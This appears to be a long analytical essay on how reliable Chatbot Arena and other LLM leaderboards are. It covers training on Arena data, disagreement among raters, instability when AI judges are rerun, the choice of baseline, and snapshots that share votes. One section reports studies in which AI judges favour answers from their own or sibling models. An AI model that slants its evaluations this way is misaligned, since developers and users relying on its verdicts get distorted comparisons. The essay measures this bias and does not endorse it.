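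"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports an experiment that trained three copies of a small Cohere model, with 7 billion parameters, for the same number of steps. The copies differed only in the share of their training data that came from Arena battles, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, multilingual tasks, mathematics and code. Each copy then answered the 500 English prompts of Arena-Hard, and GPT-4o judged its answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta model of similar size. The copies also took MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge unrelated to Arena.

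| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Equivalent gap to Llama in Arena points | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | −205 | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | −51 | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | −1 | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms. Each win rate has a sampling margin of about ±4 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the improvement. MMLU scores fell slightly, and Singh and colleagues concluded that the gains were specific to prompts like Arena's.

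The MMLU scores only weakly support that conclusion. The copy trained with 70% Arena data scored higher than the one with 30%, so scores do not fall steadily as Arena data increases. There is also little reason to expect that training a model to write better answers would change which multiple-choice option it picks. The copies trained on Arena data might have improved just as much on open-ended prompts from another source, but the experiment did not test this.

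Arena also objected that the 112% figure does not represent its live site, because Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge and no human votes. Singh and colleagues had cited a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard and Arena's human rankings. But that correlation was measured across a varied group of models, and it does not establish that training which raises a model's Arena-Hard score raises its score from human votes equally. Arena is right that the experiment does not show a 112% gain on the live site, and the 2025 NeurIPS abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes the gain as one on Arena-Hard. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since Arena runs the leaderboard and Cohere enters models on it.

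Even a much smaller effect than the one in the experiment could matter for narrow leads. If a tenth of the 204-point improvement carried over to a leading model and human voters, the gain would be about 20 points, more than the gap between most adjacent models at the top of the leaderboard. But the leading models have had far more training than Cohere's small one, so they probably have less to gain, and nobody outside the companies knows how much Arena data they use.

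Memorising repeated prompts could explain only a small part of such a gain. If 7.3% of a month's prompts were exact repeats, and training raised a model's win rate on those from 50% to 60%, its overall win rate would rise by 0.7 percentage points, or about 5 Arena points. That would exceed Carbon's 4-point lead on 16 November, though Arena's later filtering of common prompts would remove some of the gain. Learning the style and subjects of Arena's prompts could also help the model on the other 93%.

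Those subjects are not representative of what people ask elsewhere. Singh and colleagues point out that Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded long documents, and that many of its visitors are software developers. In a released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

*How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, a reply to the dispute, proposes releasing all of Arena's data so that every company can train on it equally. It argues that Arena always tests models on fresh votes, so a model that has learned to please Arena's visitors really does please them. Releasing the data would make comparisons between companies fairer, but if every company then tuned its models to the same visitors, Arena scores would be a poorer guide to how models do on other prompts.

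## Testing leads with new human raters and AI judges

To separate the effect of the raters from that of the prompts, an experimenter can keep the same prompts and answers and collect new verdicts from other people or an AI judge. The new verdicts often differ from the old ones on individual pairs, but many of these differences cancel out in the totals. A narrow lead is at risk when the net change is as large as the lead.

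### Two people and one pair of answers

Two people who read the same pair of answers often choose differently. *BrowserArena* (2025), which compares AI agents on tasks on real websites, collected 165 new ratings from paid participants on Prolific to check its original votes. The new raters agreed with one another 57.6% of the time, and their majority matched the original vote on 63.2% of the tasks. Much of the disagreement was over when to call a tie, and agreement between raters rose to 83% when tie votes were excluded.

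Experts also disagree. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts compared research ideas written by language models, and agreement on overall quality was 56.8%. People agree more when the difference is easy to see. In *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (2025), models animated moving dots to look like a living figure. Two experts re-judged a sample of the comparisons the public had voted on, and they agreed with each other about 95% of the time and with the public 84% to 89% of the time.

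Low agreement does not widen a margin of error, because a vote in a close contest is about as unpredictable as a coin toss whatever the reason. It does affect what happens when the raters change. Suppose A wins 52% of its battles with B. Here are three simplified explanations:

| Why A wins 52% | Two people judge the same pair | One person judges the same pair twice | What could move the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
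| Everyone agrees, and A has the better answer to 52% of prompts | Always agree | Always agrees | New prompts |
| 52% of people always prefer A's style, and the rest always prefer B's | Agree half the time | Always agrees | New raters |
| Everyone is almost guessing, with a slight lean toward A | Agree half the time | Agrees half the time | Only sampling error |

Arena normally collects one vote per battle, and all three explanations would produce the same 52 wins in every hundred. A second person's vote on the same pair would confirm or rule out the first explanation. Separating differences in taste from noise would require asking the same person again after they had forgotten their first choice. All three explanations surely apply to real voters, in proportions that cannot be determined from Arena's votes.

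The same crowd can also change its standards. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studies how people's standards have risen, using Arena votes on fixed model versions, whose answers should not have got worse. A general rise should have little effect on one model's lead over another, since the same visitor judges both answers in a battle. But the lead would change if visitors became stricter about a fault, such as padding, that one model shows more often.

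### Crowd workers and experts

The most direct measurement of how new raters change a ranking is in *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), which analysed MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons among six models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts had rated every pair. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, so the "expert majority" often depends on the rule for breaking ties. Across the rules Jha tried, the crowd and the experts picked opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of pairs.

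Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 pairs where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. Even on these pairs, the crowd workers and experts gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time and named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. These are probably the easier pairs, so Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum. On MT-bench, whose expert ratings had been hard to overturn by removing votes, the benchmark's authors and the recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of the 246 comparable pairs.

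Most of the disagreements between the crowd and the experts cancelled out, and both groups ranked the six MultiPref models in the same order. Each model's win rate changed by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points from one group to the other, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The gap between two models' win rates changed with a standard deviation of 2.6 points.

Some of that 1.9-point movement is sampling noise, which is at most about 1 point because each model appeared in about 3,500 comparisons. Subtracting the variances leaves a real shift of at least 1.6 points per model, or about 2.3 points in the gap between two models. That is roughly 15 Arena points, three times the 5 points assumed for h, the shift between settings, in the earlier worked example.

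If h is 15 points, a model with a true lead of 4 points among one group of raters would also lead among the other about 61% of the time, even with unlimited votes from both. The figure rises to 75% for a 10-point lead and 91% for a 20-point lead. The estimate of h comes from only six models. Also, crowd workers and screened experts probably differ more than Arena visitors do from one month to the next.

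Jha's calculation leads to a similar warning. Two of the six models were 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of trading places, but did not. Jha estimates that if models were spread evenly over the same range, the chance of at least one moving would be 86% with ten models and above 99.9% with twenty. In support, Jha notes that the same method gives 28.1% for six models, while resampling the real data gives 28.2%. That match is partly a coincidence, because the 28.1% assumes that neighbouring models are all 4 points apart. The real gaps were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, and with those the method gives a chance well above half. The exact figures for larger boards are therefore rough, but crowded boards almost certainly reorder more easily.

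*Ideation Arena* looks more reassuring. It removed a random half of its experts 200 times, and the resulting rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.980 with the full ranking. (Spearman's correlation, like Kendall's tau, is 1 when two rankings match exactly.) But the full ranking included the remaining experts' votes, and all of the experts came from one panel. As with tau, a high correlation for a whole ranking is also weak evidence that its narrow leads would persist.

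A wide lead can change size without reversing. In the moving-dots test, OpenAI's o3 beat Alibaba's Qwen3-32B in 61.8% of the sampled battles according to the public, and in 63.2% and 64.7% according to the two experts. These differences come from a handful of battles, but the same 3-point shift could create or erase a narrow lead.

AI judges also agree with one group of human raters more than another. Jha ran three open-weight judges, two from Alibaba and one from Google, on MultiPref. All three agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Developers who report that a judge agrees with humans therefore need to specify which group of raters they compared it with.

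### The same AI judge, run again

Developers who use an AI judge usually fix its version and set its temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero, expecting the same verdict every time. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested this with four judges on one cloud platform: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. Each judged the same saved answers from ten models ten times, on tests that included Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

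The AI judges did not always give the same verdict when rerun. Between any two runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard and 5.3% on AlpacaEval 2. Its verdict varied across runs on one comparison in eight, and any two runs disagreed on about 40% of those. Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its Arena-Hard verdicts.

The totals were much steadier. No model that beat the baseline in one run lost to it in another, and each judge ranked the same model first in all ten of its runs. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the members of the top three and the top five also stayed the same.

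Models with nearly equal win rates sometimes swapped places when the judge was rerun. On AlpacaEval 2, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick won 39.6% of its comparisons with the baseline and the older Llama 3.3 70B won 39.3%, a difference equivalent to about 2 Arena points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as judge, reversed their order in four of its ten runs, about as many as expected. With 805 instructions and 5.3% of verdicts changing between runs, the gap between two models should have a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points, so a lead of 0.3 percentage points should reverse in about 36% of runs. A lead of 2 percentage points, equivalent to about 14 Arena points, should reverse in fewer than one run in a hundred.

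Near-ties could also change the other judges' rankings of models. Sonnet 4.5's Arena-Hard top three had different members in more than half of all pairs of runs. Haiku 4.5 gave very steady verdicts, but its top five still differed in at least 36% of pairs because two models were almost tied for fifth place.

Surviving ten reruns is still weak evidence for a lead, because the prompts, the answers and the judge's preferences stay the same. Ayyagari resampled the prompts and the runs separately. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged Arena-Hard, variation between its runs left three of the nine pairs of models ranked next to each other too close to separate. The limited number of prompts left six pairs too close, as did both sources of uncertainty combined. The gap between two models would vary by up to about 2.4 percentage points with a new set of 805 instructions, three times as much as with a new run.

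Small changes in procedure can affect verdicts more than a rerun does. When Jha swapped the order of the two answers, the three open-weight judges reversed their verdicts on 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of pairs. When Jha changed only the required output format, from a structured record to a single character, one judge gave the same verdict in both formats on only 47.2% of 500 pairs. Of the outright reversals, 146 moved from the first answer to the second and 3 moved the other way. Careful experimenters account for order by asking for each verdict in both orders, but the output format can still bias every verdict in a test.

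### A different judge on the same answers

Ayyagari also listed 15 expected orderings, such as a company's newer or larger model beating its older or smaller one. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 12 of them in all ten runs, but only eight held for every judge in every run. Kendall's tau between two judges' rankings ranged from 0.87 to 0.96 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 0.42 to 0.87 on Arena-Hard. A tau of 0.42 means that two judges put 13 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders. A length limit cut off some Arena-Hard answers, which may have increased the disagreement.

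Two judges can disagree even when both predict human preferences reasonably well, so a test also needs human votes. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, used Arena's public release of votes from April to July 2025. They preregistered their hypotheses, prompt and analysis, fixing them before collecting the verdicts they report. They kept battles with a single question and a vote for one of the two answers, then selected nine models that formed 33 pairs with 111 to 183 battles each. They used 1,000 of these battles to check their software and 4,000 for the results.

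Five judges each judged all 4,000 battles twice, once with the answers in each order. If a judge chose different models in the two orders, Han and Kim recorded a tie. They then fitted one Bradley–Terry ranking to the human votes and a separate one to each judge's verdicts.

| Judge | Kendall's tau with the human ranking | Pairs in a different order, of 36 | Correct conclusions on the 23 clear pairs |
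|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 15 of 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 17 of 19 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 | 7 of 14 |
| Majority of the five | 0.78 | 4 | 20 of 21 |

Han and Kim had predicted that the judges would often disagree with individual votes but still rank the models much as people did, with a median tau above 0.8. The judges did disagree with the votes, but the median tau was only 0.67. GPT-6 Luna's ranking was hardly related to the human one. A majority vote of all five judges did worse than either of the two best judges alone.

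The last column covers the pairs on which human voters had a clear favourite. The denominators vary because some judges had no statistically significant preference on some pairs. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed with the human voters on 22 of the 23, but GPT-6 Luna agreed on only 7 of the 14 pairs where it had a significant preference, which is no better than chance.

Those 23 pairs were the easy cases, because Han and Kim counted a pair as clear if the human win rate was more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. With about 120 battles per pair, that takes a win rate of about 59%, or a lead of about 60 Arena points, three times the limit for a narrow lead. The score of 22 out of 23 therefore gives no information about narrow leads. There were also too few human votes to confirm a narrow lead, since about 900 battles per model leave a margin of roughly ±23 Arena points on each score.

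Requiring a second judge from another company to agree is a common precaution, but it added nothing when the judges were Haiku and Flash-Lite. They agreed on all 23 clear pairs, including the one both got wrong. Pairing either of them with GPT-6 Luna removed most of Luna's errors. Seven of the eight shared conclusions were right, but the other 15 comparisons were left without a conclusion. The verdicts alone don't show whether two judges agree because both are good or because they share a mistake.

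Collecting more verdicts from the same judge does not solve this, because if the judge leans against the human preference, they only measure that lean more precisely. Even with as many as 100 verdicts, GPT-6 Luna failed to settle on the human direction for 16 pairs, Opus 5.5 for eight and Sonnet 5.5 for six. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts per pair to reproduce the human direction reliably on 22 pairs, while eight of the pairs needed 50 or more human votes. A judge whose preferences match the voters' is thus less noisy than the voters.

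This study is also limited because each battle has only one human vote. When Haiku, Flash-Lite and GPT-6 Luna all chose a winner, all three disagreed with the human voter in 15.8% of battles. If their disagreements were unrelated, that figure would be only 3.5%. Han and Kim cannot tell whether the judges share a bias or the voter made an unusual choice that any competent rater would have disagreed with.

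GPT-6 Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result. Han and Kim also dropped a sixth judge after seeing the three Anthropic judges' results, for what they describe as logistical reasons. Neither point affects the main comparison much, because the two larger Anthropic judges also agreed less with the voters' ranking than the two cheap judges did. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may put more weight on correctness and less on presentation. A low tau with Arena's ranking shows that a judge's preferences differ from those of Arena's visitors, but not whose preferences are right.

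### Judges that favour their own answers

An AI judge may favour models from its own company. *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, which Arena published in September 2026, reports that AI judges chose their own answers 70% more often than people did. If people chose a model's answers in 40% of its battles, for example, that model as a judge would choose them in 68%. Han and Kim write that twelve models judged 1,460 English battles from 2026 that already had human votes. Most of the models favoured their own answers and those of sibling models. They agreed with one another far more often than with the human voter. When all twelve chose the same answer, the voter had chosen it only 60.6% of the time.

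Han and Kim measured the same tendency by company. They compared each judge's scores with the human votes in battles that included exactly one model from a given company. Flash-Lite favoured Google's models by 19 percentage points more than it favoured other companies' models. By the same measure, Opus 5.5 favoured Anthropic's models by 17 points and Sonnet 5.5 by 13, while Haiku 4.5 marked them down by 14. GPT-6 Luna showed no clear preference for OpenAI's models but rated Anthropic's about 25 points higher than the voters did. All five judges rated the models from Mistral and Alibaba lower than the voters did.

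These leans are several times larger than a narrow lead, which is at most 3 percentage points. In a close contest, the lean of a judge from either company could easily decide the result, and GPT-6 Luna's treatment of Anthropic shows that a judge from a third company is not necessarily neutral. Ayyagari found a possible example on Arena-Hard, where Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked itself above Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, while all three Claude judges ranked Gemini below Qwen. The answers cut off by the length limit may also have contributed to this disagreement.

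A judge may prefer its own answers for reasons other than favouritism. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, ask whether more capable judges might simply write better answers, in which case they would be right to prefer them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, suggest that a judge that cannot solve a problem may pick its own wrong answer because it repeats the same mistake when judging. It might pick that answer whoever had written it. Comparing judges with human voters, as both Arena and the team of Han and Kim did, partly addresses the first explanation, since people would also tend to prefer better answers. When testing a narrow lead, the size of a judge's preference for its own answers matters more than the cause.

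### A ranking that held across judges

*LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result. Three judges from different companies evaluated the same 1,300 answers: OpenAI's GPT-4o, ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Thinking Pro and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their rankings had Spearman correlations of at least 0.847, and the study found no bias toward a judge's own model family. GPT-4o agreed almost perfectly with human experts, with a kappa (a measure of agreement that allows for chance) of 0.907, compared with a median of 0.22 between judge and voter in Han and Kim's study.

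Much of the difference comes from the task. LLMEval-Fair uses questions from Chinese university examinations, and a judge marks each answer from 0 to 3, mainly for correctness, so two judges who know the subject should give similar marks. Arena's voters and judges choose between two answers that may both be acceptable, so their verdicts depend more on taste. GPT-4o's agreement with experts on exam answers is therefore no reason to expect it to agree with Arena's voters on tasks such as writing a wedding speech.

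The models' scores were also further apart. The 17 models that Zhang and colleagues present in detail scored from 78.8 to 93.7 out of 100, and a wide range helps keep a rank correlation high. A Spearman correlation of 0.847 still allows closely ranked models to swap places. In Han and Kim's study, the rankings from Haiku and Flash-Lite had a Spearman correlation of 0.967 with the human ranking, compared with 0.783 for those from Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

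Zhang and colleagues concluded that there was no family bias after measuring differences of up to 0.12 marks out of 3, or 4 points on their 100-point scale. Models next to each other in their ranking are less than 1 point apart on average, and DeepSeek-V3 leads Qwen3-235B by 90.36 to 90.32. Their evidence shows that changing the judge preserves a broad ranking when answers can be marked right or wrong, but not that a lead as small as DeepSeek-V3's would survive.

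### The choice of fixed opponent

The choice of baseline model can also affect a narrow lead on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, ran 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard's second version and used each model in turn as the baseline. As a reference, each of five judges also compared every pair of models, about 866,000 comparisons in all, to produce a ranking that needs no baseline.

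With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a model from the middle of the table. The ranking based on it had a tau of 0.957 with the full comparison, so about 5 of the 231 pairs of models were in a different order. The worst baseline was o3, the strongest model, with a tau of 0.818 and about 21 pairs in a different order. The prompts, answers and judge were the same in both cases.

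A very strong or very weak baseline does little to distinguish the other models. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts gave no information about how the others compare. With a very weak baseline, nearly every model wins. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that two models received different verdicts on 45% of prompts when o3 was the baseline, compared with 61% for o3 Mini, the most informative choice.

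The baseline can also change which kinds of prompt count. Suppose that A is better than B at coding and B is better than A at writing, and that a test has equal numbers of prompts of each kind. These invented win rates fit the Bradley–Terry formula for each kind of prompt:

| Baseline | A on coding | B on coding | A on writing | B on writing | A overall | B overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
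| Very strong at coding | 10% | 8% | 50% | 54% | 30% | 31% |
| Weak at writing | 55% | 49% | 88% | 90% | 71.5% | 69.5% |

In a direct contest, A would win 56% of the coding battles and 46% of the writing battles, or 51% overall. But B scores higher against the baseline that is very strong at coding, because that baseline beats both models on nearly every coding prompt and so hides A's advantage there. The ranking reverses without any change in the models or any mistaken verdict.

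Changing the baseline affected the results at least as much as changing the judge. When each judge compared all pairs, its tau with Arena's human ranking was between 0.33 and 0.51, a difference of 0.18. Changing only the baseline moved the tau by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a baseline close in strength to the models under test, which for leading models means a strong one. They recommend direct comparisons when there are only two or three models, so a narrow lead between two models should be tested by comparing them directly.

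### A judge trained on Arena's votes

Arena has built a judge specifically to predict its own voters' choices. Arena introduced AutoEval scores on 30 July 2026, so that a new model could have a score before enough people had voted on it. Behind them is a reward model, a language model that gives each answer a number, which Arena trained on millions of past votes. Arena describes the procedure in four steps:

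1. Sample real prompts from the live site, together with another model's answer to each.
2. Have the new model answer the same prompts.
3. Score both answers with the reward model, and convert the difference into a probability that the new model would win.
4. Combine these probabilities with people's votes on all the other models, and fit the usual Arena scores.

Arena reports that the reward model predicts Arena votes 8% to 10% more accurately than general-purpose judges such as GPT-5. To test the AutoEval scores, Arena trained a version of the reward model on data through April 2026 and used it to score models released later. The models' ranking by AutoEval score had a correlation above 0.98 with their ranking by live votes, and most AutoEval scores were well within the live scores' confidence intervals.

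Arena also checked how often AutoEval picked the better model of a pair, using more than 40 test models and treating the later live scores as correct. AutoEval was right over 90% of the time when the live scores differed by more than 10 points, and always right when they differed by more than 15. Arena considers two models within 5 points of each other indistinguishable even in live voting.

This is better evidence about narrow leads than any of the other judge studies offer, because gaps of 10 to 20 points are narrow. But if AutoEval got every pair more than 15 points apart right, then all its errors among pairs more than 10 points apart were on those 10 to 15 points apart. These are probably a small minority of the pairs more than 10 points apart, so AutoEval may have been right about them much less than 90% of the time.

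The agreement is also stronger evidence about Arena's visitors than about other people. Arena trained the reward model to reproduce its visitors' preferences, so if they like an answer for its formatting, AutoEval will tend to score it highly too. When AutoEval and later votes agree on a 15-point lead, the lead is probably not a sampling accident and would probably recur among similar visitors. But the comparison cannot show whether experts would prefer the same model. The agreement may not last even among Arena's visitors. Arena notes that their preferences change over time and that the reward model has to keep learning from recent votes.

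## Following leads through later leaderboard snapshots

Arena has published its text leaderboard since May 2023, so anyone can check whether an old lead lasted. The history Arena released in April 2026 covers ten arenas and gives the publication date of every entry. For the text arena, it includes each board both with and without style control.

### How long a leader stays first

An outside tally of the text board's month-end leaders shows 21 changes over the 43 months from May 2023 to November 2026. The leader changed in half of the month-to-month steps, and a model stayed on top for about two months on average. The tally misses any model that took and lost first place within a month. A company can lead for much longer than a single model. For example, OpenAI's versions of GPT-4 led from May 2023 until March 2024.

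A change of leader is evidence against an earlier lead only if both models were already on the board. Usually the more obvious explanation is a new release. CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*, a March 2026 copy of the board, lists the thinking version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first with 1502 points. It was still first on 8 April, according to the Japanese bank MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026). By 18 November the same model, which Arena now lists as Opus 4.6 High, was seventh with 1503 points. All six models above it had joined the board after April, so none of the models it led then had passed it.

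Arena notes that the average score of the top five models rose from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500 by April 2026. That is about 14 points a month, so a 4-point lead equaled roughly nine days of progress. The top score has risen more slowly since, from 1502 in March to 1527 on 22 November, or about 3 points a month. Even at that pace, a new model would probably erase a 4-point lead within a month or two, whether or not the lead was real.

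### Seven narrow leads followed

The table follows seven leads of less than 10 points, each between two models that were on the board at both dates. The September scores come from an undated copy of Arena's page, except those for the first Fable 5 lead, which come from the 7 September board.

| Leader and rival | First date | Lead | Later date | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon over Gemini 4 Argon | 16 November 2026 | 4 | 22 November 2026 | 7 |
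| Claude Opus 4.6 High over Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 1 | 16 November 2026 | 7 |
| Claude Fable 5 over Opus 4.6 High | 7 September 2026 | 2 | 16 November 2026 | 1 |
| Opus 4.6 High over Muse Spark 1.2 | September 2026 | 5 | 16 November 2026 | 10 |
| Fable 5 over Muse Spark 1.2 | September 2026 | 6 | 16 November 2026 | 11 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 over Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | 7 | 16 November 2026 | −4 |
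| Grok 4.1 over Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 December 2025 | 5 | 16 November 2026 | −11 |

Five of the seven leads kept their direction and two reversed. Four of the five grew, whereas shrinkage predicts that leads get smaller on average, but seven cases are far too few to test that prediction. The cases are also not independent, because Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 lost 7 points between September and November, which widened two of the leads in the table and reversed a third. They are not a random sample either, since the September page listed only models that offered good performance for their price.

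The Grok reversal has the longest record. Arena added Grok 4.1 on 17 November 2025 and Opus 4.5 on 26 November, so Grok's 5-point lead on 1 December rested on less than a week of votes for Opus. By 8 April, MUFG's list had Opus 4.5 in 13th place and Grok 4.1 outside the top eighteen. The order had therefore flipped before May, when Arena began to count battles drawn from ordinary chats. Those battles may have widened the gap, since their prompts are harder and Opus 4.5 does unusually well on expert prompts.

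MUFG's list also allows a slightly wider check, though it gives ranks without scores. Seven of its top thirteen models appear by name on the board of 18 November, and they form 21 pairs. Nineteen pairs kept their order over those seven months. The two that reversed were among the four pairs that had been adjacent in April. Gemini 3 Flash had been one place above the thinking version of Opus 4.5, and the thinking version of Grok 4.1 had been one place above the ordinary Opus 4.5.

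Scores for new entries can change faster. Gemini 4 Neon appeared on the leaderboard of 18 November with 1518 points, 7 ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder. Four days later both models had 1512. A new model's score is based on few votes, so a drop of this size is unsurprising. But Arena also changed the model's label from "High" to "xHigh" reasoning in those four days, so the two scores may be for different reasoning settings.

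### Snapshots that share their votes

Narrow leads look very stable over a week. Thirteen of the top fifteen models on the 22 November leaderboard were also on the 16 November one. On 16 November, 41 pairs of these models were between 1 and 9 points apart, and all 41 pairs were in the same order six days later.

A lead that persists in a later snapshot is much weaker evidence than it seems, because the later board contains nearly all the votes behind the earlier one. Arena's total rose from 9,191,536 votes on 18 November to 9,241,799 on 22 November, an increase of about half a percent. Longer gaps leave a large overlap too. Messenger Bot's *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026) gives a total of 5,781,909 for 11 April, which is 63% of the total in mid-November.

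We can work out how much agreement the overlap produces by itself. Suppose two models are exactly equal, so that whichever leads does so by luck. If they had n₁ votes each at the first snapshot and n₂ at the second, the chance that the second shows the same leader is

1 − arccos(√(n₁/n₂)) / 180°

| Votes at the second snapshot | Chance that a lucky lead keeps its direction |
|---|---|
| 1% more | 97% |
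| 10% more | 90% |
| 50% more | 80% |
| Twice as many | 75% |
| Seven times as many | 62% |
| New votes only | 50% |

With 1% more votes, we would expect about 40 of 41 pairs of identical models to keep their order. The perfect record over one week is therefore about what we would see whether the leads were real or all luck.

The overlap between snapshots depends on how quickly the two models being compared gain votes, which varies widely. Argon went from 10,083 votes in late October to 20,779 by mid-November, so about half the votes behind its score were new within about three weeks. Opus 4.6 High gained only about 1% more votes in the same period. Later snapshots meaningfully test a lead between two recent releases within a month, but may take a year to do so for two established models.

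### Estimating the score on the new votes

Readers can remove the overlap, at least roughly. If the later score is treated as an average of the old votes and the new ones, weighted by their numbers, then

score on new votes = S₂ + (S₂ − S₁) × n₁ / (n₂ − n₁)

where S₁ and S₂ are the two published scores and n₁ and n₂ are the model's vote counts on the two dates. The change in the score gets larger when we divide it among the new votes, because the old votes were holding it back.

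The two versions of Opus 4.6 suit this calculation because both gained many votes. In March, according to CodeSOTA, the thinking version scored 1502 ± 6 from about 12,000 votes and the ordinary version scored 1501 ± 6 from about 13,000. On Arena's board of 16 November, the thinking version scored 1503 from 84,375 votes and the ordinary version scored 1496 from 89,177.

- Thinking version: 1503 + 1 × 12,000/72,375 = 1503.2
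- Ordinary version: 1496 − 5 × 13,000/76,177 = 1495.1

On the new votes alone, the thinking version leads by about 8 ± 5 points. Its March lead was 1 ± 8 points. About 85% of the votes behind each November score arrived after the March copy, so this is close to a real repeat test, and the thinking version stayed ahead. The March lead was almost no evidence that it would, because with an 8-point margin, a 1-point lead leaves either model almost equally likely to be the better one.

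The same formula is unreliable over short intervals. Argon's score fell from 1522 to 1520 in the week after 16 November. If it collected about 3,500 votes that week, its average weekly rate since late October, the new votes alone would give it a score of 1508. But Arena rounds scores to whole points, so the real fall could have been 1 to 3 points, and the estimate could be anywhere from 1502 to 1514. The sampling margin on 3,500 votes adds about ±12 points. For a model with 84,000 votes, 1,000 of them new, a one-point rounding error becomes an 84-point error in the estimate.

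Rounding is only one reason for caution. Arena fits the scores of all the models at once, and a simple average of votes only approximates the result. Arena also gives a battle less weight when its two models have been compared often, so a thousand new votes may count for more or less than a thousand old ones.

Vote counts can change for reasons other than new voting. On 5 August 2025 Arena began to include battles against models no longer listed, which raised the totals without changing any score. A later count can also be lower. Muse Spark 1.1 had 46,121 votes on the board without style control in late October and 45,519 on the standard board in mid-November, either because Arena removed some votes or because the two boards count them differently. Newly counted votes may also have been cast earlier. After Arena began to include battles from ordinary chats in May 2026, it added earlier ones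 dating back to March.

### Scores that drift as the pool changes

A retired model receives no new votes, but its score can still change. Suppose half of its battles were against one opponent, and later votes raise that opponent's score by 10 points. Refitting the scores then raises the retired model's score by about 5 points, because its past opposition is now rated as stronger. A retired rival that never met this opponent gets no such increase, so the lead between the two retired models can change or even reverse.

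This drift is small over a few months. A version of Google's Gemma 2 9B retrained by outside researchers scored 1280 in September and 1281 in November, and Mistral Small 24B stayed at 1274. Neither model received new votes between late October and mid-November.

The starting point of the scale can also shift over the years. The recipe that Huang and colleagues describe pins Mixtral 8x7B at 1,114 points, but the model has 1,197 on the board of 16 November, so the live board evidently no longer uses the old anchor. Such a shift doesn't change the gaps between models, but it makes one model's scores from different years incomparable. Some of the 500-point rise in the leaders' average may come from such shifts, which would make the real pace of progress slower than 14 points a month.

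### Changes in the rules

Arena has also changed how it turns votes into scores, and it has usually applied the new method to old votes. A lead can therefore grow, shrink or reverse when the method changes, even if the models and their answers stay the same.

Style control has the largest visible effect. Arena introduced it in August 2024 and still publishes a board without it. Comparing a late-October copy of that board with the standard board from mid-November roughly shows the size of the effect, because many models had almost the same number of votes on both. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro had 4,067 votes on one and 4,064 on the other, and an OpenAI model had about 27,000 on both. The Xiaomi model leads the OpenAI model by 72 points without style control (1491 to 1419) and by 7 points with it (1480 to 1473).

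Style control can also reverse a narrow lead. Claude Fable 5.1 is 22 points ahead of Fable 5 without style control but 2 points behind it on the standard board. Between the two copies, Fable 5.1's vote count grew by about a quarter and Fable 5's by about 3%, too little to explain a 24-point swing. Both orders are valid. The board without style control ranks models on their answers as visitors received them, and the standard board estimates which model visitors would prefer if both wrote at similar length and with similar formatting.

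Arena's changelogs date the other main changes:

| Date | Change | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2025 | Limits repeats of the most common 0.5% of prompts and drops conversations that try to identify a model | Removes about 10% and under 4% of votes |
| 23 July 2025 | Gives a battle less weight the more often its pair has met | Wider margins and more ties |
| 17 September 2025 | Drops votes from visitors with statistically anomalous voting patterns | No figure published |
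| 13 January 2026 | Applies all these filters more consistently to old and new votes | Minimal changes in rank, larger changes in score for models with few votes |
| 12 May 2026 | Counts battles drawn from ordinary chats | More votes, narrower margins, slight shifts in score |

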